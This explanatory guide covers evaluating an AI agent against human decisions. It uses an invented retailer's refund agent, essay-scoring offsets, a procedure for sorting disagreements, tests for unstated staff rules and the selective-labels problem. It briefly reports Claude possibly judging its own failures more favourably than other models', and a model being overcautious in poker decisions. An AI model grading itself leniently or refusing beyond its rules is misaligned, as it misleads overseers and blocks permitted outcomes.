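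The table shows how this can leave the agreement rate almost unchanged. Across all languages, the model matched ETS on 57.6% of low essays, 84.9% of medium ones and 73.0% of high ones. The table compares the number of matches these rates would have produced for German and Japanese speakers with the number the model achieved.

| First language and ETS band | Essays | Matches at average accuracy | Actual matches | Difference |
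|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, low | 15 | 9 | 3 | −6 |
| German, medium | 412 | 350 | 262 | −88 |
| German, high | 673 | 491 | 576 | +85 |
| **German, all** | **1,100** | **850** | **841** | **−9** |
| Japanese, low | 233 | 134 | 149 | +15 |
| Japanese, medium | 679 | 577 | 624 | +47 |
| Japanese, high | 188 | 137 | 97 | −40 |
| **Japanese, all** | **1,100** | **848** | **870** | **+22** |

The model tends to pull all scores towards the middle, so it often places high essays in the medium band. It scores German speakers higher, which keeps more of their high essays in the band ETS gave them and adds 85 matches. The higher scores also move medium essays into the high band, which removes 88 matches. The model scores Japanese speakers lower, which keeps many of their medium essays from being scored too high but pushes their high essays down. The gains and losses nearly cancel in both groups,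 and agreement is 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers.

Scoring errors don't cancel out for an individual writer. When ETS rated an essay high, the model agreed 51.6% of the time for Japanese speakers and 85.6% of the time for German speakers.

Counting errors by direction, as the approval gap does, wouldn't reliably expose this either. The model placed 84 of the Japanese speakers' low essays too high and 91 of their high essays too low. Those errors almost offset each other, even though the group's scores were low for their band throughout. A refund agent could approve too many small claims from one group and reject too many large ones, and that group's approval gap could still be zero. The retailer would also need to split the group's disagreements by claim size.

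### Two explanations for the offset

Gayed checked whether the model favored languages that were common in its training essays and found no sign of it. Korean and Spanish had almost equal numbers of training essays, 56 and 52, but their offsets had opposite signs. He leaves two explanations open.

One explanation is that the offset reflects real differences in quality that three broad bands can't capture. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5. If German speakers' high essays are mostly near 5 and Japanese speakers' mostly near 4, the model is right to score them differently. The other explanation is that the model is biased, and its scores depend partly on habits of phrasing, structure or error that come from a writer's first language and that the scoring guide doesn't count. Both explanations could be true.

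The study's figures give some support to the explanation that the essays really differed in quality. ETS put 61.2% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17.1% of Japanese speakers'. In a group with so many strong writers, a medium essay is more likely to be near the top of its band, or to be a high essay that the raters underrated. Even a perfect scorer would then give German speakers' medium essays a higher average score than Japanese speakers'. If so, the offsets should follow each group's overall level. Ranking the 11 languages by their share of high essays does give almost the same order as ranking them by offset (the rank correlation is about 0.96). Gayed emphasizes a divide between European and East Asian languages, but Hindi is near the top of both rankings, Arabic near the bottom and Italian around the middle.

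This doesn't rule out bias. The model may have learned that certain turns of phrase usually appear in weaker essays, and may mark down good essays that contain them. Such a bias would produce much the same ranking. An earlier study, which Gayed cites, found that a version of GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers the most of four groups, but it used the same essays and the same bands, so it can't separate the explanations. Gayed had neither ETS's original scores nor an independent second rating of a sample of the essays, either of which could separate them.

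The retailer can rule out one version of this effect without new data. If a group sends weaker requests overall, the ones staff reject should be weaker too, and an accurate agent should approve a smaller share of them. Staff reject half of the requests from new accounts and a quarter of the others, which suggests that new accounts send weaker requests. But the invented agent approves 42.5% of the rejected requests from new accounts and only 6.5% of those from other accounts, so something else must explain the gap.

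## Sorting disagreements by cause

The invented retailer knows that its agent approves far more new-account requests than staff do, but not what to change. To find out, someone has to read the 180 new-account requests on which the agent and staff disagreed and record the cause of each disagreement. An engineer can help if the agent misread a receipt, but if the staff member misread it, changing the agent to match would make the agent worse.

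Knowing which side erred isn't enough, because the remedy also depends on how the agent went wrong or what the policy left out.

### Categories and their remedies

| Category | Definition | Invented refund example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error: facts misread | The agent takes a wrong fact from the documents | It takes the delivery date for the purchase date and accepts a late return | Improve how the agent reads documents |
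| Agent error: rule misapplied | The agent has the facts and the rule, but its decision doesn't follow from them | It notes that opened software is not refundable, then approves the refund anyway | Reword the instruction, or check the rule with ordinary code |
| Agent error: information missing | The agent decides without a fact or a current written rule that the staff member had | A colleague promised the customer by phone that a late return would be fine | Give the agent the information, or have it pass such cases to a person |
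| Human error | The staff member's decision breaks the policy or overlooks facts, and no rule justifies it | The staff member misses the second page of a receipt and rejects the request | Correct the decision and leave the agent alone |
| Suspected unstated rule | Staff seem to apply a condition that is in neither the policy nor the agent's instructions | A request from a five-week-old account meets every written condition, but the staff member rejects it and notes "new account", as colleagues have done | Find out whether the rule exists and whether it should |
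| Policy gap | The policy is silent, contradictory or open to more than one defensible reading | The policy allows 30 days but doesn't say whether they run from purchase or delivery | Have the policy's owner decide and write it down |
| Difference of judgment | The rule is clear, but competent people weigh the same facts differently | The policy excludes goods with "heavy wear", and the photos show a scuffed pair of boots | Tolerate some disagreement, or send such cases to a person |
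| Recording fault | The log or the test setup misstates what one side saw or decided | A customer's photo was lost when the retailer copied the request into the test system | Fix the log and leave the case out of the comparison |

Missing information and recording faults can look alike. The test is whether the same disagreement would have happened in real use. The lost photo would have reached a live agent, so that case is a recording fault. If the agent has no access to call notes, then after launch it will still miss promises made by phone. That counts as agent error, even if the agent correctly handled everything it saw.

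A quick way to confirm that information was missing is to supply it and run the agent again. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied small AI agents that repeated a question the user had already answered, at rates of 45% to 67% across three models. The repetition, which had looked like a flaw in the models, stopped once the software showed each agent its own previous question.

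Policy gaps are also easy to confuse with differences of judgment, but a clearer policy would settle only the gaps. *Validate Your Authority* (2026), which tests how well language models classify the way courts treat earlier rulings, contains a borderline example. A court wrote that an earlier ruling led to inequitable results and refused to follow it. The model labeled this as criticism, while the human label was "not followed". The paper calls both labels defensible and treats the mismatch as a difference of interpretation. By the definitions above, it is a policy gap, because a one-sentence rule on which label takes priority would settle it.

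### Seven questions in a fixed order

Two coders who know the definitions can still choose different categories if one looks for the agent's mistakes first and the other looks for the staff member's. A list of questions in a fixed order removes that difference. The coder stops at the first "yes" and counts a mistake only if correcting it would change the decision of whoever made it.

1. Would the disagreement disappear if the log and the test setup had worked properly? If so, it is a recording fault.
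2. Did the agent misread a fact, or lack a fact or current written rule that the staff member had? If so, it is an agent error (facts misread or information missing).
3. Does the agent's decision break a written rule that it had? If so, it is an agent error (rule misapplied).
4. Did the staff member misread or overlook a fact? If so, it is a human error.
5. Does the staff member's reason, or the way colleagues decide similar requests, point to a condition that isn't in the policy? If so, it is a suspected unstated rule.
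6. Does the staff member's decision break the written policy? If so, it is a human error.
7. Could a clearer policy have settled the case? If so, it is a policy gap. If not, it is a difference of judgment.

Question 5 comes before question 6 because, in the reverse order, nearly every unstated rule would count as human error. A staff member who rejects a request that meets every written condition has broken the written policy. The label includes "suspected" because one file isn't enough to show that staff apply a condition consistently, which takes separate tests.

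In the earlier example, the agent rejected a request made 34 days after purchase, and the staff member approved it. If the staff member miscounted the days, the first "yes" comes at question 4 and the case is a human error. If the agent didn't know about a colleague's promise or a longer limit, the first "yes" comes at question 2 and the case is an agent error. If the coder can't tell from the log which of these happened, they should mark the case "unclear" instead of guessing.

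### The 180 disagreements among new accounts

Suppose the retailer's coders go through the 180 cases with these questions and get the following result.

| Invented refund example: cause | Cases | Share of the 180 disagreements | Share of the 800 new-account requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected unstated rule | 96 | 53% | 12% |
| Agent error | 38 | 21% | 4.75% |
| Human error | 28 | 16% | 3.5% |
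| Policy gap | 18 | 10% | 2.25% |
| **Total** | **180** | **100%** | **22.5%** |

To keep the example simple, there are no recording faults or differences of judgment. A real log would probably contain some of both.

If the retailer had marked the agent wrong in all 180 cases, it would have concluded that the agent gets 22.5% of new-account requests wrong. The coders found an agent error in only 38 of those cases, or fewer than 5% of new-account requests. Fixing all 38 would raise the agreement rate for new accounts from 77.5% to 82.25% but no further, because the other 142 disagreements don't come from anything the agent misread, misapplied or lacked under the written policy.

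If the engineer instead trained the agent to copy the staff's decision in every disputed case, the agent would learn the staff's 28 mistakes. It would also settle each of the 18 policy gaps the way one employee happened to, and adopt a rule about new accounts that nobody at the retailer has examined. That rule might be a sensible precaution against fraud, or it might be unfair to honest new customers.

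In all 96 suspected-rule cases, the agent approved a request that staff rejected. These cases account for 12 points of the 20-point approval gap among new accounts, so the retailer should investigate the suspected rule first. It should also sort a sample of the 320 disagreements from older accounts. If the same reason keeps appearing there, the rule isn't specific to new accounts.

### What sorting has found elsewhere

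The share of disagreements caused by human error varies a lot. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a language model decided which of 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, an AI agent would need for each of 60 office tasks. An expert labeled the same tasks without seeing the model's answers, then reviewed the 20 disagreements and found 10 human errors, 8 model errors and 2 ambiguous cases. Treating the expert's original labels as correct would have counted the 10 human errors as model errors.

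However, the same person made the labels and judged the disagreements, and read the model's justifications before judging, which may have swayed the decisions. The result also didn't hold for a vaguer question in the same study, how sensitive each task's data was. On that question, the expert sided with the human label in 17 of 24 disagreements and with the model in 6.

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer human errors. It compared language models with researchers choosing papers for six literature reviews, and attributed 5 of 108 disagreements to human error. About 60% came from the models' misreadings. For example, one model accepted a diabetes study for a review of women in open-source software because the study mentioned open-source software. Most of the rest came from terms with unclear boundaries or abstracts with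 too little information.

The contrast is probably due to the quality of the human decisions. In four of the six reviews, the reference was a consensus among two or more researchers, who would have caught many of each other's errors. The retailer compares its agent with one employee's everyday decision, so it should expect more human errors than Mäntylä and colleagues found.

In many disagreements, nobody has made a mistake. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies under identical instructions. They compared the models with one student at a time and noted whether the other two students agreed with each other. In the seven studies where the students were most consistent, the models' agreement with the third student averaged about 0.89 on texts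 where the other two agreed and 0.66 on texts where they split. In the other seven studies, the figures were 0.81 and 0.65.

No model can match everyone on a text that divides people, so the lower figures don't show that the models did worse there. The retailer can run a similar check by giving a disputed request to two more staff members who haven't seen either decision. If those two disagree, a policy gap or a difference of judgment becomes more likely than a plain error.

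Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for one study, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The increase roughly measures how much of their disagreement came from gaps in the instructions, although reading the texts a second time may also have raised agreement. The remaining disagreement would come from differences of judgment and carelessness.

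A few gaps can cause most of the disagreements. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a language model to classify errors in reference lists written by other models. It labeled the content of each faulty field as partly correct, taken from a different paper or invented. A person relabeled 521 fields, and their labels matched the model's on 80.4% of them.

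Two questions accounted for 66 of the 102 disagreements. One was whether a related type of entry, such as "miscellaneous" for a journal article, counts as partly correct. The other was whether a preprint's identifier counts as belonging to a different paper once the work has been published. Excluding the two fields concerned raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. If a sentence on each question had settled all 66 cases, the agreement rate would have been 93%.

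Noyan found a similar concentration in a set of 600 tasks. In 46 cases, a task needed a permission that the rules denied to the department, even though the task was plausible work for that department. After five changes to the policy and the departments' limits, a newly generated set of tasks had only three such conflicts. It therefore makes sense to look for repeated reasons in the coders' notes before fixing cases one at a time.

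A poker experiment in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows that the mix of agent errors matters too. The models had to write their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand, the decision rule and their decision on separate lines, so Wang could check whether an error came from a bad estimate or from a decision that contradicted the model's own numbers and rule.

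| Share of classified errors | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied the rule, it was too cautious 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such mistakes from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%. The same instruction would probably do little for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which rarely misapplied the rule but often estimated its chances badly.

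A refund agent that misapplied its rules this consistently would keep erring in the same direction, which would look like approval bias to someone who sees only the decisions. The retailer can adopt Wang's method by having the agent log the facts, the rule and the decision on separate lines. A language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but a decision that contradicts the logged rule is still a defect.

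### Whether two coders reach the same category

A tally of causes is of little use if another coder would have produced a different one. Coders can agree closely when they follow an ordered procedure. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to false accusations of error, had experts sort 60 cases along a six-way decision path. They chose the same path in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.88. The paper's protocol requires relabeling the affected cases whenever a scoring rule changes, and the retailer should do the same if it rewords one of the seven questions.

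*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) reports worse results with a model as the coder. Claude Sonnet 5 sorted the failures of 12 language models on math problems in 11 languages. One category was for answers in which the model noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers judged a sample of the same answers and almost always agreed with Claude on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93). When two people judged whether a wrong answer belonged in that category, their kappa with each other was 0.66, but each person's kappa with Claude was below 0.10.

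Even with a kappa of 0.66, two coders at the retailer who used the categories in the proportions shown above would disagree on about 39 of the 180 cases, one more than the total number of agent errors. The suspected rule would probably still be the largest cause, but the difference between 38 agent errors and 28 human errors is too small to read much into. Two people should therefore sort all 180 cases independently, and the retailer should report their kappa with the tally.

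The order of the sorting questions can also change the result. In Beesetty's study, half of the failures fit more than one category, and the program assigned each failure to the first category that matched. Reversing the order of two of the tests changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models. Across all possible orders, the share of failures in the noticed-and-dropped category ranged from 26% to 76%.

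The seven refund questions have the same weakness. If the agent misread a purchase date and the staff member wrote "new account" in the note, the case counts as an agent error only because question 2 comes before question 5. To measure the effect, coders can answer all seven questions for every case, and the retailer can count again with question 5 first. Moving it can only raise the number of suspected-rule cases. If the number rises from 96 to 100, the order hardly matters, but if it rises to 130, many cases have two causes and the retailer should report the overlap.

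Disagreement between coders can also reveal a fault in the data. Claude put 27 of 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in Beesetty's sample in the noticed-and-dropped category, while the two rounds of human reviewers put 4 and 8 there. The translated problems turned out to be missing a clause that the official answer depended on, and many of the models had correctly solved the problem as translated.

Sorting disagreements into finer categories doesn't always add information. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a poster at an ICLR 2026 workshop, Wawer and Chudziak had five AI agents judge 600 posts from a hate-speech collection. The researchers sorted the posts into four groups by whether the agents reached the same verdict and whether they gave similar reasons, and expected each group to show a different level of disagreement among human raters. Instead, the four groups effectively formed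 two, split by whether the agents' verdicts agreed. Where the verdicts differed, human disagreement averaged 0.81 when the agents' reasons were similar and 0.76 when they weren't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In a follow-up with 1,000 posts, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) found in *Knowing When to Escalate* that the four-way scheme correlated with human disagreement at 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a simple measure of how much the agents' reasons differed. The gain is within the margin of error, and they caution that the scheme doesn't reveal why people disagree. A company should merge categories that its coders can't reliably tell apart. If the retailer's coders keep mixing up policy gaps and differences of judgment, for example, it can send both to the policy's owner.

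### When a model can do the first sort

At five minutes per case, each coder can sort the 180 disagreements in 15 hours, so the retailer doesn't need a model to sort them. A company with tens of thousands of disagreements might need one.

The model should get the same instructions as the human coders. In Beesetty's first attempt, Claude had a broader definition of the category than the people, and its prompt told it to look for evidence of every kind of failure. When Beesetty gave the same model the people's instructions word for word, its kappa with one group of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the 106 cases where both gave a definite answer. That is close to the 0.66 between people. The new instructions also allowed the answer "unclear", which Claude used for 26 of 142 cases.

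A model is best suited to questions it can answer by comparing documents, dates and written rules, mainly questions 1 to 4 and 6. Questions 5 and 7 depend on how a department works and what its policy is for, so on those the model should only make suggestions for people to check. A stronger model doesn't remove this limit. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 regraded 40 proofs on which cheaper models and a human grader had disagreed. It didn't see the earlier grades, and it disagreed with the human on 45% of the proofs. Some disputes were about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, and whoever sets the grading standard has to decide that.

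It is also safer to sort the failures with a different model from the one that runs the agent. Claude was one of the 12 models in Beesetty's study, so it sorted its own failures too. It found evidence of more than one cause in 10.9% of its own failures, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% of the other models' failures. Claude's mistakes may have been clearer, or it may have judged them more favorably, but the study doesn't show which.

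To check the model, two people should sort a sample of cases without seeing the model's labels. The company can then compare the model's kappa with each person to the kappa between the two people. It should also compare how often the model and each person use each category, because a model that finds agent errors twice as often as people do will distort the tally. The sample has to include difficult cases and enough cases from every important segment. Beesetty's early sample covered only the six languages on which the models did best, and in it Claude and the reviewers used the category about equally often. The large difference appeared only when the sample included the other languages.

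The sample must also be independent of the rules that the model follows. Credal's *Tool Calling Quality, pt 1* (2026) describes how the software vendor's staff settled disagreements between AI judges and human raters in 61 sessions, turned the results into rules, and had a model apply them to another 280 sessions. Agreement with the human labels on whether an agent had used its tools appropriately rose from 48% to 95%. But the rule for that question required the model to accept the human rater's label unless it found at least two clearly redundant tool calls, so the rule itself produced much of the increase. A better test would have used new sessions that people sorted without seeing the model's choices.

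## Telling an unstated human rule from an agent error

The invented retailer's coders found 96 new-account requests that the agent approved and staff rejected, apparently because of a rule that isn't in the written policy. Suppose the same three facts recur in the notes on these cases: the account is new, the claim is large and the customer sent no photo. The retailer has to establish whether the rule exists before deciding whether the agent should learn it or staff should drop it.

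### Why staff follow rules that nobody wrote down

People often can't put what they know into words, or as the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) found a measurable example in math tutoring, described in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to pupils' mistakes and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 examples of real mistakes, each with a novice's and an expert's response, and had it write its own guide.

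People with no experience of tutoring math then responded to new mistakes. On a 10-point scale, those without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 below. Those with the guide drawn from examples did about as well as the experts. Most of that guide's advantage was in warmth. It included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, which the interview guide listed only among many other options. GPT-4o also graded the responses, so the scores may have been biased toward its own guide, although the researchers got similar results with other models. A company that only asks its staff which rules they follow will probably get an incomplete list.

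Other rules start with a single case. For example, a clerk pays a large claim that turns out to be false and warns a colleague, and a year later the whole team is wary of large claims without photos. New employees learn the habit by watching. The essay raters who seemed to cap the score of any essay full of errors may have learned their rule in a similar way.

Staff may also know a fact that isn't in the file. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the records of a fictional company, using questions for which the obvious record gives the wrong answer. In one case, a contract showed that a customer was owed no discount, but a salesperson had promised one at the end of a recorded call. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of 24 attempts. On the two hardest questions, where the agents had to work out which of several similar records the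 company relied on, the 12 agents were right only once in a combined 72 attempts. The strongest agents searched least on these two questions and never declined to answer.

In that test, the company's systems at least contained the evidence. An agent can't follow a rule that exists only in people's heads, and it has no reason to suspect that one exists. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that confidently submitted a well-formed program. The program failed every test because it broke a convention that the requirements never mentioned, and nothing the agent could see suggested that anything was missing.

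The retailer can look for a candidate rule by comparing cases instead of asking for rules in general. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes the repertory grid, an interview technique from psychology that developers of early expert systems adopted. The interviewer presents a few cases and asks how they differ. A clerk who can't list the department's rules may still be able to explain why one of two similar requests looks suspicious. A language model can also read past decisions and propose rules, as in the tutoring study, but rules found by either method are guesses that still need to be tested.

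### Five questions, in order

| Question | What the answer decides |
|---|---|
| Does the written policy settle the case? | If it supports the staff, the agent made an error. Otherwise, continue |
| Do staff decide alike when asked separately? | If not, the cause is one person's habit or a difference of judgment |
| Does the suspected rule predict decisions that nobody used to write it? | If not, the rule is wrong or incomplete |
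| Does changing only that condition change the staff's decision? | If not, staff are reacting to something that usually accompanies it |
| Does the policy's owner endorse the rule, and is it lawful? | If so, the agent needs the rule. If not, staff should stop applying it |

The order saves work, because reading a policy takes an afternoon and an experiment with staff takes weeks.

### Does the written policy settle the case?

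Suppose the retailer's policy entitles customers to a refund for damaged goods if they report the damage within the time limit and give an order number. It doesn't mention photos, claim size or account age. All 96 requests meet its conditions, so the policy supports the agent's decisions. If the policy had required "reasonable evidence of damage" instead, it wouldn't have settled these cases, because a written description might or might not be enough.

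Written policies often settle less than their authors think. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for gaps in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve the simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Each agent gets a written policy and tools for actions such as changing a booking, and its score depends on matching one official answer per task. Cao read both policies clause by clause and applied four tests:

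- **Scope:** does the clause cover this situation?
- **Boundary:** does it deal with edge cases, such as a change that costs nothing?
- **Composition:** is it clear how it combines with other clauses?
- **Assumption:** does it depend on something that it never states?

The tests led to five categories of gap. Cao counted 17 gaps, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's.

| Kind of gap | Gaps | Example |
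|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover the situation | 4 | Customers can't modify a basic economy ticket, but may they cancel it and book again? |
| A clause omits an edge case | 6 | Can a customer get compensation for a delay without changing or cancelling the booking? |
| A rule depends on an undefined term | 4 | When do the "last 24 hrs" start? |
| Clear rules combine in an unclear way | 3 | After upgrading from basic economy, may a customer change flights? |
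| Clauses conflict | 0 | In the only candidate, the official answer was wrong under any reading |

Cao found all 17 gaps before looking at any agent's behavior, then checked them against 1,968 attempts by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. Each model had tried each of 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four times. A task counted as affected if an agent had relied on an unclear clause and a competent person could have defended the same decision. Five of the gaps affected seven airline tasks. No shop task was affected, because the shop's software blocks the doubtful actions whatever the policy means.

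| Success rate on airline tasks | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| **All three** | **37%** | **51%** |

GPT-5 lost the most. In one attempt, a customer complained about a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that the booking had to change first, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for the right amount, $150. It scored zero because the official answer did not change the flights. The next version of the benchmark revised all seven tasks, but two of them have opposite answers to the same policy question.

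The list of gaps is stronger evidence than the success rates. With only seven tasks, each counted as one observation, GPT-5's 32.1% has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Cao looked for affected tasks largely among those that agents had failed, and that selection alone would lower the success rate on them. Some failures also had other causes. On one compensation task, all four of Kimi's attempts failed, mostly because of tool errors, before it reached the question of compensation.

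Cao argues that the affected tasks can't simply be harder, because then the strongest model should have lost the least. But if a few tasks are hard for every model, the one that does best on the other tasks can lose the most. The audit also covers only two policies from one benchmark, and Cao had to judge which readings were defensible. The airline's policy was more complicated than the shop's and less protected by software, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

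The retailer can apply the same four tests to its own policy in a day or two, ideally before the parallel run. If the tests show that the policy doesn't settle the photo cases, the remaining questions still matter, because staff may have decided those cases consistently anyway.

### Do staff decide alike when asked separately?

To see whether staff share the rule, the retailer can take 30 of the 96 requests, mix them with ordinary ones so the test isn't obvious, and give each to three staff members who haven't seen it. They should work separately, because people who discuss a case tend to converge on one answer. The original rejection doesn't count as a vote, since the retailer chose the case because of it.

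Staff reject 43% of the new-account requests that the suspected rule doesn't cover. If they treated the 30 requests no differently, all three would reject the same request about 8% of the time (0.43³). If each of them applied the rule 90% of the time, all three would reject it 73% of the time (0.9³). Both figures assume that the three decisions are independent, but three people will also agree on a plainly bad claim without any special rule. The retailer should therefore compare the result with how often all three reject the ordinary requests in the same batch.

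### Does the suspected rule predict new decisions?

The retailer writes the rule as a condition that anyone can check: staff reject a claim if the account is less than six months old, the claim is over $200 and there is no photo. It then counts every claim that meets the condition, including those on which the agent and staff agreed.

| Invented refund example: new-account requests | Requests | Staff reject | Share rejected |
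|---|---|---|---|
| Over $200, no photo | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Over $200, with photo | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| $200 or less, no photo | 300 | 129 | 43% |
| $200 or less, with photo | 280 | 121 | 43% |

Staff reject 108 of the 120 requests that meet the condition and 292 of the other 680, a difference of 47 percentage points, give or take 7. A large claim or a missing photo alone makes no difference, but the two together more than double the rejection rate. If the retailer also checks older accounts and finds that staff reject large claims without a photo no more often than other requests, then account age is part of the rule too.

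The agent approves 96 of the 108 requests (89%) that staff reject under the photo rule. It also approves 74 of the 292 (25%) that staff reject for other reasons. That is still about four times the figure for older accounts, so the photo rule doesn't explain the whole problem. Judging by the coders' tally, the rest is a mixture of agent errors, human errors and policy gaps.

Because the retailer wrote the rule after reading many of these cases, it should also test the rule on fresh ones. It could use half of the requests, set aside beforehand as in the search for segments, or next month's decisions. Half of the requests would include about 60 matching ones, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points.

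The 12 matching requests that staff approved are also worth reading. Perhaps the parcels never arrived, so there was nothing to photograph. Adding this exception would make the rule fit better, but almost any rule fits past cases if it has enough exceptions. The new version therefore needs to be tested on new decisions too.

A company that can't have cases reviewed repeatedly can estimate how consistent its staff are from past decisions. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) did this with calls to a child-abuse hotline, each handled by one worker. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and looked for cases where its predictions were nearly certain. But if one person on the night shift handled all the cases of some kind, the model would have learned only that person's habits. The researchers therefore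 calculated how each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more.

More simply, the retailer can recount the table, leaving out one staff member at a time. If the 90% falls sharply when one person is left out, the rule isn't the department's. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest, for example, counting a decision as consistent when the model predicts it with at least 95% probability. The photo rule, at 90%, would narrowly miss that threshold, so it may have exceptions the retailer hasn't found, or some staff may not follow it.

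### Does changing only that condition change the decision?

The requests that meet the condition may also share something else, for example coming mostly from one region or involving one brand of phone, and staff may be reacting to that. The retailer can find out by copying real requests, changing one fact, and having staff decide them, as in the matched-case tests of AI models. It should randomly assign which version each person gets, and nobody should see both versions of the same request.

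Suppose staff reject 45 of 50 large claims without a photo when the account is two months old, but only 13 of the same 50 when it is four years old. The difference is 64 percentage points, give or take 15, so account age itself affects their decisions. If the agent decides both versions the same way, much of its disagreement with staff arises because it ignores account age.

Photos are harder to test because adding one also adds evidence, so the added photo should show only the damage the customer already described. People may also be more careful in an exercise than in their daily work, so it is better to put the copies into the normal queue and block any payment.

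### When staff know something that isn't in the file

Sometimes no recorded condition predicts what staff do. They may be using information that isn't in the file, or their decisions may vary for no good reason. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test to tell these apart:

1. Pair cases that are identical in every recorded feature.
2. Count how many of the human decisions were wrong, judging by what happened later.
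3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap its two decisions if the coin lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the previous step 1,000 times or so. The p-value is roughly the share of repetitions in which the shuffled decisions did at least as well as the real ones.

If people use only the recorded features X, their decisions Ŷ don't help predict the outcome Y once X is known (Y ⊥ Ŷ | X). Swapping decisions between cases with identical features should then leave the error rate unchanged on average. If swapping usually adds errors, the people knew something that wasn't recorded.

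Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, whom doctors had to admit or send home. A standard risk score for such patients is based on nine characteristics. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time, judged by which patients went on to need hospital care. Admitting only patients with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time, but it would have sent home 3% of the patients who needed care, compared with about 1% for the doctors.

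Yet the doctors knew something that the score didn't capture. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two (p < 0.001). In the other pairs it would have changed nothing, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. The test doesn't show what the doctors knew, but they may have asked about blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. An algorithm can be more accurate than people and still lack information that they have.

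The test wouldn't detect the photo rule, because account age, claim size and photos are all in the file. It could detect that clerks recognize a repeat fraudster's voice on the phone. No two refund requests have identical text, but Alur and colleagues point out that cases can instead be matched on an algorithm's prediction, such as a fraud score from the agent. The retailer would also need to know how each case turned out.

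### Why outcomes can't simply settle who was right

The four questions so far show whether staff follow a rule, but they don't test whether the rule is good. The natural way to check the rule is to see which claims were fraudulent, but the retailer usually finds that out only after paying, for example when it inspects the returned goods. It never learns whether a rejected claim was honest.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a human decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers described a similar problem, verification bias, in 1983. It arises when doctors order the test that would confirm a disease only for patients they already suspect of having it.

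D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. When loan officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. When the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, no loan was made, so there were no repayment records to check.

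The retailer has the same blind spot where it most needs to see. Among new accounts, it can learn the outcome of the 10 human-only approvals but of none of the 170 agent-only approvals. Suppose all 10 human-only approvals were justified. If all 170 agent-only approvals were justified too, the agent's error rate would be 20 points lower than the staff's. If none were, it would be 22.5 points higher. The width of this range depends only on the number of agent-only approvals:

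width of the range = 2 × agent-only approvals / all cases = 2 × 170 / 800 = 42.5 points

The formula treats paying a false claim and refusing an honest one as equally bad. D'Amour derives a more general formula, in which one error can be worse than the other.

Testing the agent only on paid claims doesn't solve the problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing a credit algorithm on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to the few approved cases that resemble the rejected ones. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the person deciding saw information that isn't in the record. Staff approved only 12 of the 120 photo-rule requests, probably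 because something about those 12 reassured them, so the approved requests are a poor guide to the other 108.

Even a known outcome is an imperfect measure of how good a decision was. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, outcomes depend partly on luck. A clerk who pays a well-documented claim that later proves false may still have decided sensibly.

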